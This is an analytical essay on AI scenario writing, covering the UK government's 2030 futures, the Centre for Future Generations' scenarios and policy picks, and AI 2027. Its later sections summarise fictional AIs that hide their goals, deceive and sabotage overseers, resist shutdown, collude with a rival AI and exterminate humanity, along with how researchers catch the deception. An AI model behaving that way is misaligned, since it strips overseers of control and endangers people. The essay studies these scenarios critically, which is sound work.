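# Exploratory and advocacy purposes in AI scenarios

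## Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A scenario describes a course of events, usually set in the future. Military planners, oil companies, governments and climate scientists have written them since the mid-twentieth century, and in the 2020s scenarios became a popular way of writing about advanced artificial intelligence. A typical AI scenario proceeds month by month or year by year as companies build more capable systems, governments respond well or badly, and the world changes greatly.

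Some AI scenarios are exploratory and map several plausible futures. Others present the writer's single best guess, and others advocate a policy by describing what happens when governments adopt it or fail to. Many scenarios combine these purposes. AI 2027, a widely read example from 2025, joins a forecast to two contrasting endings. Combining purposes makes a scenario hard to judge. For example, a scenario might say that in 2028 a company hands its research over to its own AI systems. If this is the writer's best guess, evidence that 2028 is too early counts against it. If it belongs to one of five alternative futures, the same evidence hardly matters, so long as 2028 is possible. If it sets up an argument for regulation, readers need to examine whether the regulation would help.

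A scenario does not in itself include a claim about how likely it is, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range, that can later be checked against events. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods", and its later poster for policymakers, *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, takes the same position. Other researchers use the word more loosely. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, count predictions as scenarios because many practitioners do, while admitting that the founders of the field would have objected. The looser usage is hard to avoid with AI, where authors do offer whole stories, called predictive scenarios, as their best guess.

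Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, has the strongest claim to be the founder of the scenario method. In the late 1940s he began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and Leo Rosten, an acquaintance in the film world, suggested calling them "scenarios", according to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, two planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, took up the method and by 1972 were using it to warn their managers of a coming disruption in oil supply. The disruption came in autumn 1973 and made the method famous. Kahn told critics that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", a reply quoted in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008). Wilkinson and Kupers, in a history for the Harvard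 Business Review (2013), likewise maintain that Shell's practice was never really about prediction.

### What a reader may want to know

Börjeson and colleagues classify scenarios by the question the user needs to answer. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", explorative ones "What can happen?", and normative ones "How can a specific target be reached?" Researchers still sort scenarios this way, as in *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how scholars imagine the social effects of computing. Each category has two types, which Goeminne and Mutombo describe in full in *The Field of Scenarios*. The examples in the table are invented and involve a labour ministry worried about AI and office jobs.

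| Question | Type | What the ministry might ask |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Forecast | How many people will work in call centres in 2030 if things go the likeliest way? |
| What will happen? | What-if | How many, if the largest bank automates its call centres next year? |
| What can happen? | External | What could foreign AI prices, which we do not control, do to jobs here? |
| What can happen? | Strategic | What could follow, in several different worlds, if we pay for retraining? |
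| How can we reach a target? | Preserving | How do we keep unemployment under 5% with the tools we have? |
| How can we reach a target? | Transforming | How do we keep it there if the present tax system stands in the way? |

Explorative scenarios look further ahead than what-if scenarios. Their authors try to make the futures in a set differ in structure, whereas a what-if study changes one event and follows the consequences. Goeminne and Mutombo concede that the two types overlap in practice. In normative work, planners often choose a desirable end point first and then look for a path to it from the present, a method called backcasting. POSSUM, a study of sustainable transport, set goals for 2020 that included a 25% cut in carbon dioxide emissions and an end to public subsidies for every form of transport, and then examined which policies could achieve them. A scenario of this kind, which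 shows a future its authors recommend and the steps to it, is called a prescriptive scenario.

The IPCC defines normative scenarios more broadly, as those in which the author fixes a good or bad future in advance and sets out the actions that would achieve or avoid it. This broader definition is useful for AI scenarios because under it a story of catastrophe can be as much a recommendation as a story of success.

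### Purpose, form and use

Advocacy has no row in the table because an advocacy scenario can take any of the six shapes. It is any scenario whose main purpose is to win support for a policy, whether or not its author says so. A forecast of mass unemployment, for example, can be advocacy for a tax. Börjeson and colleagues come close to the difficulty when they count among a scenario's "users" people who receive it without asking for it. The author has chosen the question for these readers.

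It helps to distinguish a scenario's purpose (what its author wants it to do), its form (one story, a set of stories, or one story that splits into different endings), and its use (what people go on to do with it). A reader who knows one of these can infer little about the others.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes candidly how Shell used scenarios to change its managers' views. In September 1972 his team showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption struck around 1975, and the three stories differed in how the world coped: through private enterprise, through government intervention, or not at all. In the B family, the world somehow found enough energy. The set was explorative in form, but the planners thought the A family most likely, and they wrote the B family to show managers what they would have to believe to keep expecting business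 as usual. One B story required about ten years of low growth, although a boom was just beginning. Wack called another, in which the world muddled through, a "totally artificial construct". By 1973 he was describing the goal as changing how managers saw the world, starting by destroying their existing view.

Shell's 1972 scenarios were exploratory in form, but their purpose was to persuade managers of what amounted to a forecast. This was not necessarily dishonest, since Wack wanted managers to notice the weakness of the B scenarios. Still, anyone who took all six scenarios as live possibilities would have misread them. The persuasion was also less effective than is often claimed. After the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. Wack reported this himself, and because he had an interest in showing that the scenarios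 worked, the admission is more credible than the successes he reports.

Energy ministries show a different mismatch between the type of scenario and its purpose. According to *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021), government agencies commission mostly predictive scenarios, but they do so to coordinate public policy and private investment. They also limit novelty so that the scenarios look credible and reflect political consensus. The predictions are therefore partly attempts to bring about the future they describe.

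Readers can use a scenario for something other than its intended purpose. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, rested on a computer model of population, production, resources and pollution. Goeminne and Mutombo write that futures studies went out of fashion for a while partly because the model's prediction turned out wrong. In a footnote on the same page, they blame the distrust on readers, who they say misunderstood the purpose of a model that showed where the world was heading if nothing profound changed. The presence of both positions in a specialist paper suggests how easily a conditional projection can be mistaken for a failed prediction.

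Goeminne and Mutombo expect most actual scenarios to be hybrids of the predictive, explorative and normative. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) examined about 70 scenario studies in *An updated scenario typology* and found that planners often explore first and then write a narrower set of scenarios to support a decision. They also grant that all scenarios are arguably normative, because each one contains its developers' interpretations, values and interests. That is true, but used this broadly, the word no longer separates a backcasting exercise from a map of possibilities, and they keep the distinction in their own typology.

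### The odds of a whole story

Suppose a story has ten steps, and its author thinks each step is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The first three steps have a 51% chance of all coming true, and the first five have a 33% chance. At 90% per step, the whole story has a 35% chance, and each step must be roughly 93% likely for the story to be as likely as not.

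The probability of a scenario depends on how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened. Shell's planners called one scenario "three miracles" because it required huge new oil reserves. The exploration staff put the chance of finding enough at 30% in each oil province individually, and at very little in all of them at once. If there were three provinces and the finds were independent, the joint chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. If the finds were linked, for example because the geologists had underrated every province for the same reason, success in one would make success in the others more likely, and the joint chance could in principle be as high as 30%. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities as if they were independent can therefore make a scenario look far less likely than it is.

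A scenario with an 11% chance of happening can still be the best single guess available. Suppose it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of going as described and a 20% chance of going one other way, and that a departure at one step doesn't change the odds at later steps. Each scenario that departs from the main one at exactly one step then has a 2.7% chance. The main scenario is four times as likely as any of these, but there is still an 89% chance that it gets at least one step wrong. An author can therefore be right to call it the best guess while a critic is right that it very likely won't happen.

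A scenario's separate claims can be checked against what happens. It is weak criticism to say that a story with an 11% chance did not come true, and saying that much of it did means little without some idea of which parts were hard to guess. Claims with dates and probabilities can be scored together, since about eight in ten of those an author calls 80% likely should happen. Even then, a story offers fewer independent tests than it has claims, because one early delay can make every claim that depended on it fail. Readers are poorly placed to make these corrections unaided, because experiments on judgement suggest that added detail can make a story seem more likely even though it lowers the probability.

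### Modal and median years

A story also has to put its events in particular years, and the best guess for an event can be either the modal or the median year. The modal year is the single most likely one. The median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here is an invented set of beliefs about when some AI milestone will arrive.

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
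|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 5% each year | 77% by the end of 2035 |
| Later, or never | 23% in all, thinly spread | |

The modal year is 2028 and the median year is 2030. An author with these beliefs who sets the story in 2028 has chosen the most likely year, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the milestone comes later or not at all. The median is later than the mode because the milestone could come very late but can't come earlier than now, which gives the distribution a long tail.

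New evidence can also change the median without changing the modal year. Suppose the author becomes more doubtful and moves five percentage points from each of 2029 and 2030 to "later, or never". The median moves to 2032, but the modal year stays at 2028, and the story needs no rewriting even though its author is noticeably less confident that the milestone is near. A critic who compares one person's modal year with another's median may find a disagreement where there is none, or miss a real one.

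### Two contrasting endings

Many authors tell one story up to a branch point and then follow it to two different endings. Goeminne and Mutombo describe the what-if scenario in much this way, as a group of forecasts that fork at one specified event, none of which need be the most likely. Readers can't tell the author's purpose from this structure alone.

A fork in a scenario may represent uncertainty about something nobody can yet know, such as whether a training method will produce a system that does as it is told. The endings then show a range of possible outcomes. The fork may instead represent a decision, with everything else held equal, so that the difference between the endings is the effect of the choice. Or the author may prefer one branch and want the reader to choose it. Van Notten and colleagues observe that scenarios for decision support often pair a preferred "high road" with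 a "low road", and they give Scenarios for Scotland and the Mont Fleur scenarios as examples.

Clem Sunter's pair of scenarios for South Africa, inspired by Wack's work, fits all three readings. Sunter was an executive at the mining company Anglo American, and his 1987 book described a low road, on which white South Africans fought to keep apartheid, and a high road, on which they accepted a multiracial society and pursued broad economic growth. Nobody knew in 1987 which would happen, and the outcome depended heavily on what white South Africans chose. The book clearly meant readers to want the high road. It sold extremely well, and Kleiner reports the view that it helped white readers see the value of a peaceful transition, but he gives no evidence that separates its influence from other pressures in the same direction.

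The steering is hardest to see when the fork is a real decision and both endings are plausible. Suppose an author believes that AI development has a 60% chance of a good outcome if it slows down and a 40% chance if it continues at full speed. She writes one ending in which the world slows down and flourishes, and another in which it races ahead to disaster. Each ending has a 60% chance if the world takes that path. A rival with the same beliefs could write a slowdown that ends in disaster and a race that ends in prosperity, each with a still plausible 40% chance. The two pairs support opposite policies. Both writers believe that slowing down improves the odds by 20 percentage points, but neither pair conveys this, because each makes the decision appear to determine the outcome.

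## Mapping several futures: the UK government's scenarios and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

A writer who doesn't want to steer readers toward a good ending and away from a bad one can describe several futures and recommend none of them. The UK government and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, have both done this for AI. Their scenarios are exploratory in form, but CFG later used its own to choose policies, which shows how apparently neutral scenarios can come to support particular recommendations.

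### Five British futures for 2030

The UK set is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates scenarios the office wrote in 2023 and released in 2025. For the first set, the team picked five "critical uncertainties", very important factors whose outcomes nobody yet knows. It gave each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. The team then checked every outcome against every other and removed inconsistent combinations, a technique called morphological analysis. Experts voted on the remaining 13, choosing the five they judged most diverse and informative rather than the five most likely.

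For the 2026 edition, the office kept these uncertainties, with small changes, and rewrote all the stories. It made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty because the old set had combined how widely people use AI with how many jobs it replaces. It also merged one old scenario into another and added a new one, Augmented Growth, to the set of five to help give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities".

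In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of computing power and good data. AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work, and most organisations give it little autonomy. Economic growth barely rises, and most people who lose jobs are junior staff.

Progress is also slower in Open Frontier, this time because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly catch up with the best proprietary ones. Businesses adopt them cheaply, and so do criminals and hostile states, whose attacks generally outpace the defences.

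In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of a remote worker's job by 2030, but law, custom and scarce computing power keep humans involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, real wages rise, and allied countries agree on safety standards.

AI reaches the same level in the Transformation Economy scenario, but two American companies dominate the market and employers replace staff on a large scale. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Consumers spend less, which cancels almost all the growth AI was expected to bring, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

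In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, after developers automate AI research. The United States and China race each other and neglect safety. The leading AI has acquired hidden goals in training and controls critical systems, while the people in charge dismiss the warning signs.

The office scores each future from 1 to 5 on the six uncertainties and draws the results as six-axis charts.

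| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A high score isn't always desirable. A 5 for security means AI systems mostly do as their operators intend, while a 5 for labour displacement means employers are replacing large numbers of people. Readers therefore can't judge how good a future is from the size of its shape on a chart.

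The comparison is most useful where two futures share a capability score. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, yet they differ by two points on job losses and by four on cooperation. A labour ministry can learn from this pair that it can't predict employment from AI capability alone. The comparison is weaker at the top of the scale, where Take-Off is the only future with a 5 for capability and also has a 1 for both security and cooperation. Because the set has no take-off that goes well, a reader can't tell whether very fast progress has to be dangerous. The scores are also judgements. In an annex on changes since the earlier edition, the office gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, while the scenario itself has a 3, so readers shouldn't give much weight to a one-point difference.

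The office explains that a capability score of 1, the lowest, still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. A department can therefore use the scenarios to test a plan against slower progress, but not against AI that stops improving or that most people abandon.

### Likelihood and use

The Government Office for Science puts the likelihood of each scenario outside its scope. It argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities, a position that climate researchers have disputed in their own field. The office still makes some judgements of likelihood. In the foreword, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that the scenarios are not predictions, but also that it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030". The office expects in its key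 findings that a few companies will keep dominating frontier AI, and Open Frontier is the only scenario that departs from this. It also describes the middle level of capability as a continuation of current trends, so readers who trust the trend will treat Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy as the baseline. These judgements may well be sensible, but they are not quantified, and readers have to find them for themselves.

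The stories also leave out any policy intervention by the UK government. This is a fiat assumption, meaning one that is simply stipulated, and it lets officials add a policy to a future and ask what changes. It is hard to maintain consistently. In Augmented Growth, the allies who agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, so the British government must have done something. Because of this assumption, the scenarios show what may go wrong if the UK does nothing new, but officials have to work out for themselves whether a given policy would help.

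The office recommends three exercises. In a stress test, officials run a policy through all five futures, note where it fails, and look for changes that help in more than one of them. In the second, they introduce a shock. For example, they might expect safety checks on new AI systems to work, then ask what happens if nobody can test a general-purpose system for every use. The third is backcasting, in which officials choose an end point and plan back from it. Here they use exploratory scenarios to develop a recommendation based on the outcome they prefer.

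Users can also narrow the set of scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own planning and took advanced AI as given, reasoning that the question for health care was how the UK would deploy and benefit from it. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, dropped the two futures in which progress slows, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check the results. The department in effect planned as if there were no chance of a slowdown, a question the original scenarios had left open. It was concerned, among other things, that health services might become locked into particular AI platforms, but it had dropped Open Frontier, the future with the widest choice of suppliers.

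### Ten endings from Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, presents five scenarios, each of which splits into two endings. It introduces them with two variables. The first is whether AI-automated research drives fast progress towards general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The second is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several competitors develop it.

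| Scenario | Main story | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data and investment run short, and AI settles into useful but narrow work | A Bright Winter: the hype collapses and modest tools spread. Decentralised Mayhem: criminals exploit powerful open-weight models |
| Big AI | A few firms control capable agents that still need human oversight | The Agent Economy: digital workers drive growth and leave labour behind. Silicon Blackmail: the firms grow too strong for governments to challenge |
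| Arms Race | The United States and China compete for strategic advantage | Hot War: the rivalry turns into conflict over Taiwan. In the other ending, several powers settle into an uneasy balance |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident brings governments together | Licensed Utopia: a stable system of control. In the other ending, a pause frays as countries continue in secret |
| Takeoff | AI systems automate their own research, and science and medicine leap ahead | Loss of Control: AI systems try to consolidate power. The more hopeful possibility is coordinated global governance |

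The two variables are a guide for readers and did not generate the set, since two yes-or-no questions give only four combinations. The Centre for Future Generations says its team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions, cut them to nine that were reasonably independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. Nine such questions allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

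The team then worked through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without that research. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the original 512. The team sorted the remainder into about ten groups by similarity and wrote the stories year by year.

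Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on CFG's drafts. CFG left out people with direct ties to industry, whereas the UK office consulted staff at Google DeepMind and IBM. The experts received a draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November, and some sent comments until April 2025. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but it added the uneasy balance scenario after experts argued that rival states might act more cautiously.

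The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) decided against giving its scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take every possibility seriously. But it did estimate how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks on which 1 marks a strong reference solution. For the end of 2025, it gave Takeoff, its fastest scenario, a score of 1.21, which was also the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. Forecasters therefore thought AI had an even chance of outpacing all five scenarios on this measure that year. CFG presents the numbers only as illustrations, but a reader who took the scenarios as the full range of possibilities would have had a range that was too slow at the start.

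### From five futures to twenty policies

The follow-up, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, dates from early 2026 or later and recommends twenty policies for Europe that should work in all five scenarios. The reasoning is attractive because a government that doesn't know which future is coming can look for measures it would be glad to have taken in any of them. CFG listed more than forty candidates, and seven staff members scored each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also voted for their ten favourites. CFG then briefly described how each of the twenty chosen policies would fare in the five futures.

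One winning policy is public funding for research to "harden" AI models, which means making them resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data, and retraining that removes the safeguards. Open-weight models are the main concern because their developers can't recall them. The Centre for Future Generations rates the policy as very urgent and very difficult.

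In Plateau, CFG considers the research critical because open-weight models spread widely. One ending supports this view. A fictional company, OmniAI, releases a powerful open model with protections against malicious retraining, a research group breaks the protections within weeks, and a wave of automated hacking follows. In A Bright Winter, however, no such disaster occurs and the research would matter much less. CFG's single rating for Plateau does not reflect this difference.

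In Big AI, CFG rates the research as less urgent because restrictions already limit access to open models. In Arms Race it is essential, because the competitors neglect safety and someone else has to fund it. In Diplomacy it gives countries a technical project to cooperate on. In Takeoff, CFG calls it highly valuable for managing very capable systems, though researchers would also have the least time to finish it in this scenario.

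The policy helps in all five scenarios, though least in Big AI. But all five ratings depend on the research succeeding, and CFG concedes that it may be technically impossible to fully prevent misuse of a model once its weights are public. If so, the policy would largely fail in every scenario. Testing a policy across several scenarios protects against uncertainty about the things that differ between them, but not against a mistake they all share.

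Another weakness of the ratings is that staff scored each policy separately, and CFG acknowledges that the scoring doesn't capture how one policy depends on another. Yet CFG warns governments against picking policies from the list one by one, because "missing components undermine the whole". For instance, a planned international AI laboratory would need the computing power that another recommendation is meant to supply. Nobody tested how a partly implemented package would perform, although that is what European governments are most likely to end up with.

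### Is business as usual impossible?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) made its boldest claim about its scenarios in the headline of a press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. This is a claim about what can happen at all. In the text below the headline, CFG claimed only that significant transformation lies ahead "across all scenarios examined", which is a claim about the five stories. In the scenario document, CFG calls non-disruptive futures "unlikely", which is a claim about probability, and then adds that there is no business-as-usual scenario.

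The claim in the headline does not follow from the scenarios. If transformation occurs in every scenario, it is inevitable only if the scenarios cover everything that could happen, and CFG's don't. One of CFG's reasons for discarding a combination was that it was irrelevant to decisions. A future in which AI changes little gives policymakers little to decide, so this criterion tends to exclude it whether or not it is likely.

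The UK scenarios add little independent support. They also include no business-as-usual future, but the UK office defined its scales so that even the lowest scores mean more capable AI in widespread use. The two projects also shared advisers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs, whom the UK office lists under the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, appear in the acknowledgements of both.

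CFG also argues, independently of its scenarios, that existing systems can already change society fundamentally without another breakthrough, because wide use of them would alter work and cultural institutions. It adds that many people underestimate how strongly society may resist. The argument is serious, but it depends on adoption, which can lag far behind capability. The Government Office for Science reports that only about a quarter of UK firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees at those firms did. It also accepts that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if law, cost or public distrust limited its use.

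One of CFG's own scenarios, A Bright Winter, is close to business as usual. It ends in 2029 with AI in daily use and people increasingly regarding it as "just another tool in society's toolkit". Doctors consult it, programmers rely on it, and most people have had time to adapt. Whether that counts as transformation depends on the definition, which the press release doesn't give. On this evidence, CFG can fairly say that a future with no noticeable change is unlikely, but it has not shown that one is impossible.

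The press release then calls for more technical expertise in government, faster policymaking and better foresight. CFG stands to benefit from the last recommendation because it produces foresight for policymakers, but that doesn't make the advice wrong.

### How the choice of futures can favour a policy

The Centre for Future Generations' account of its method is the clearest example of how the selection of futures can favour a policy. The Centre left out any future in which strong open models spread and few people abuse them. It says it didn't do this because it thought such a future improbable. The team considered futures with serious abuse more important for policy and wanted to keep the number of stories manageable. This is reasonable for a planner preparing for trouble, but research to harden open models would be least useful in the omitted case. Suppose a government can fund either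 that research or a scheme to help small firms adopt open models. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Future | Research to harden models | Help for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Open models spread and criminals exploit them | 9 | 3 |
| Governments restrict open models | 4 | 3 |
| Open models spread and serious misuse is rare | 1 | 9 |
| Average without the third future | 6.5 | 3.0 |
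| Average with all three | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Without the third future, the research has the higher average score and the better worst score, 4 against 3. With it, the worst score for the research falls to 1, and the help for small firms does better on both measures. The result changes even though the author has recommended no scenario, given no probabilities and changed no score. Even when no probabilities are given, anyone who averages the scores, or counts the futures in which a policy does well, is treating the futures as equally likely. In the UK set, this would give a 40% chance to slow progress, 40% to a continued trend and 20% to a take-off, which are odds the office never proposed.

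Readers can't tell from CFG's actual ratings how much the omission changed the result, and the hardening research might have made the list anyway. CFG also argues that the research would reduce pressure to ban open models, a benefit that could remain even where misuse is rare.

CFG writes that it used the scenarios as "both an identification framework and a testing ground", so the same five stories helped to suggest policies and then to judge them. Some of the other policies it considered predated the finished scenarios. For example, CFG recommends a "CERN for AI", a publicly governed international laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva. It had already argued for one in October 2024 and January 2025, while it was still drafting the scenarios, though it notes that some of its earlier assumptions have changed since. Its staff later judged the idea critical in Arms Race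 and Diplomacy and useful in the other three scenarios.

The Plateau rating for the laboratory is the most doubtful. CFG says the laboratory would still be valuable there, "with limited downside", because expertise in safety remains useful even if progress slows. But CFG also insists that the laboratory must have computing power and talent on a very large scale. In A Bright Winter, the largest training run in the industry brings only modest gains, and investors flee. A public laboratory built around that much computing power could then be an expensive mistake. None of the twenty accounts of robustness describes a future in which the recommended policy does harm, although CFG's scorers were asked to look for such cases.

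## AI 2027: a forecast with a race ending and a slowdown ending

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, which tells one detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. They present the story as their best guess, whereas the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations each described several futures and declined to say how likely any of them was. The story splits in late 2027. In one ending AI kills almost all of humanity in 2030, and in the other people are settling the solar system at about the same time.

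Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had been a researcher at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, and the online edition adds notes, forecasts and explanatory boxes to the story.

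### The story up to the vote

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, when AI agents can carry out small computer tasks but often bungle them. It then follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its competitors by three to nine months and concentrates on building AI that speeds up AI research. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

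| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems fast, but fails at long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Codes better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Does most of the research, with people offering judgement |
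| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human |

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. Algorithms and growing computing power have each supplied about half of past progress, and in the story computing power keeps growing at its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI improve about five times as fast overall. The multiplier also rises slowly compared with the workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Research goes only four times faster, because extra coders bring diminishing returns and Agent-3 is still poor at judging which experiments to run. The severity of these bottlenecks is one of the main questions that sceptics and believers in the story would have to settle.

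In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, when its government starts merging the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

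Meanwhile, OpenBrain loses the ability to check its AI's goals. Agent-3 reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English text, so researchers can no longer read its reasoning. *AI 2027* concedes that its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the systems that automate research still thought in readable English. The training process rewards Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at hard tasks, and rewards honesty only where somebody can check it. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, and has almost no concern for what humans want. In a 2026 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled giving that kind of goal odds of perhaps 10% or 20%. He explained that the team forced itself to pick something, and that any specific guess about an AI's goals would have been unlikely.

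In September, researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them. Adding random noise to it improves its work on some safety tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage, and tools that scan its internal activity keep flagging thoughts of deception. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

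The fork depends on some luck, because the committee votes only if Agent-4 is caught. In a note, the AI Futures Project calls it "very plausible" that an AI as capable as Agent-4 would never get caught.

### What the vote decides

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If the same ten people vote in both endings, only two of them need to vote differently.

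After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning.

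In 2028 Agent-5 spreads through government, the military and the economy, and it manages the transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. The American and Chinese AIs, each pursuing its own goals, arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI runs on both countries' new chips. Robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030, once the AIs can survive without people, they release a biological weapon.

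If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work. The copies contradict one another, which reveals that Agent-4 had been hiding research that would have helped humans understand it. OpenBrain shuts it down and returns to models that reason in English. The first of these, Safer-1, still has the wrong goals, but researchers can read its plans. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

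The President protects OpenBrain's lead by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Researchers compare the goals they intended with the thoughts they can read, and by January 2028 they have a training method that works. Superintelligence follows, and in July the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government in a deal with the American AI. The two countries sign a treaty, and years of prosperity begin. The committee that controls the AI still holds ultimate power, and AI 2027 leaves open whether it ever gives that power up.

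The slowdown ending delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. In February 2028 the President could make a deal with China but chooses to pursue outright victory instead. In April some of the safety researchers beg for more time, and OpenBrain goes ahead without them.

The good outcome also depends on more than the vote. The interrogation has to work, someone has to find a sound training method within about three months, China has to refrain from war, and the committee members have to resist seizing power. It is especially doubtful that anyone could lock Agent-4's memory without its noticing, since Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. One author has acknowledged that this problem may make the slowdown ending less likely.

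### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over "many times", according to Kokotajlo and colleagues' preface to the printed edition. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players acted as governments, companies and AI systems, and received comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI policy and technical research.

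Supplements to the story cover computing power, the arrival of a superhuman coder, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI might develop, and security against theft. AI 2027 bases its date for the superhuman coder on measurements by METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. The length of coding task that AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI would complete software jobs that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. AI 2027 then estimates the gap between METR's tasks and real work. For each later milestone, it estimates how long human researchers would need on their own and shortens the time to allow for AI's help. For example, using invented numbers, a step that would take humans four years takes two months if AI speeds it up 24 times.

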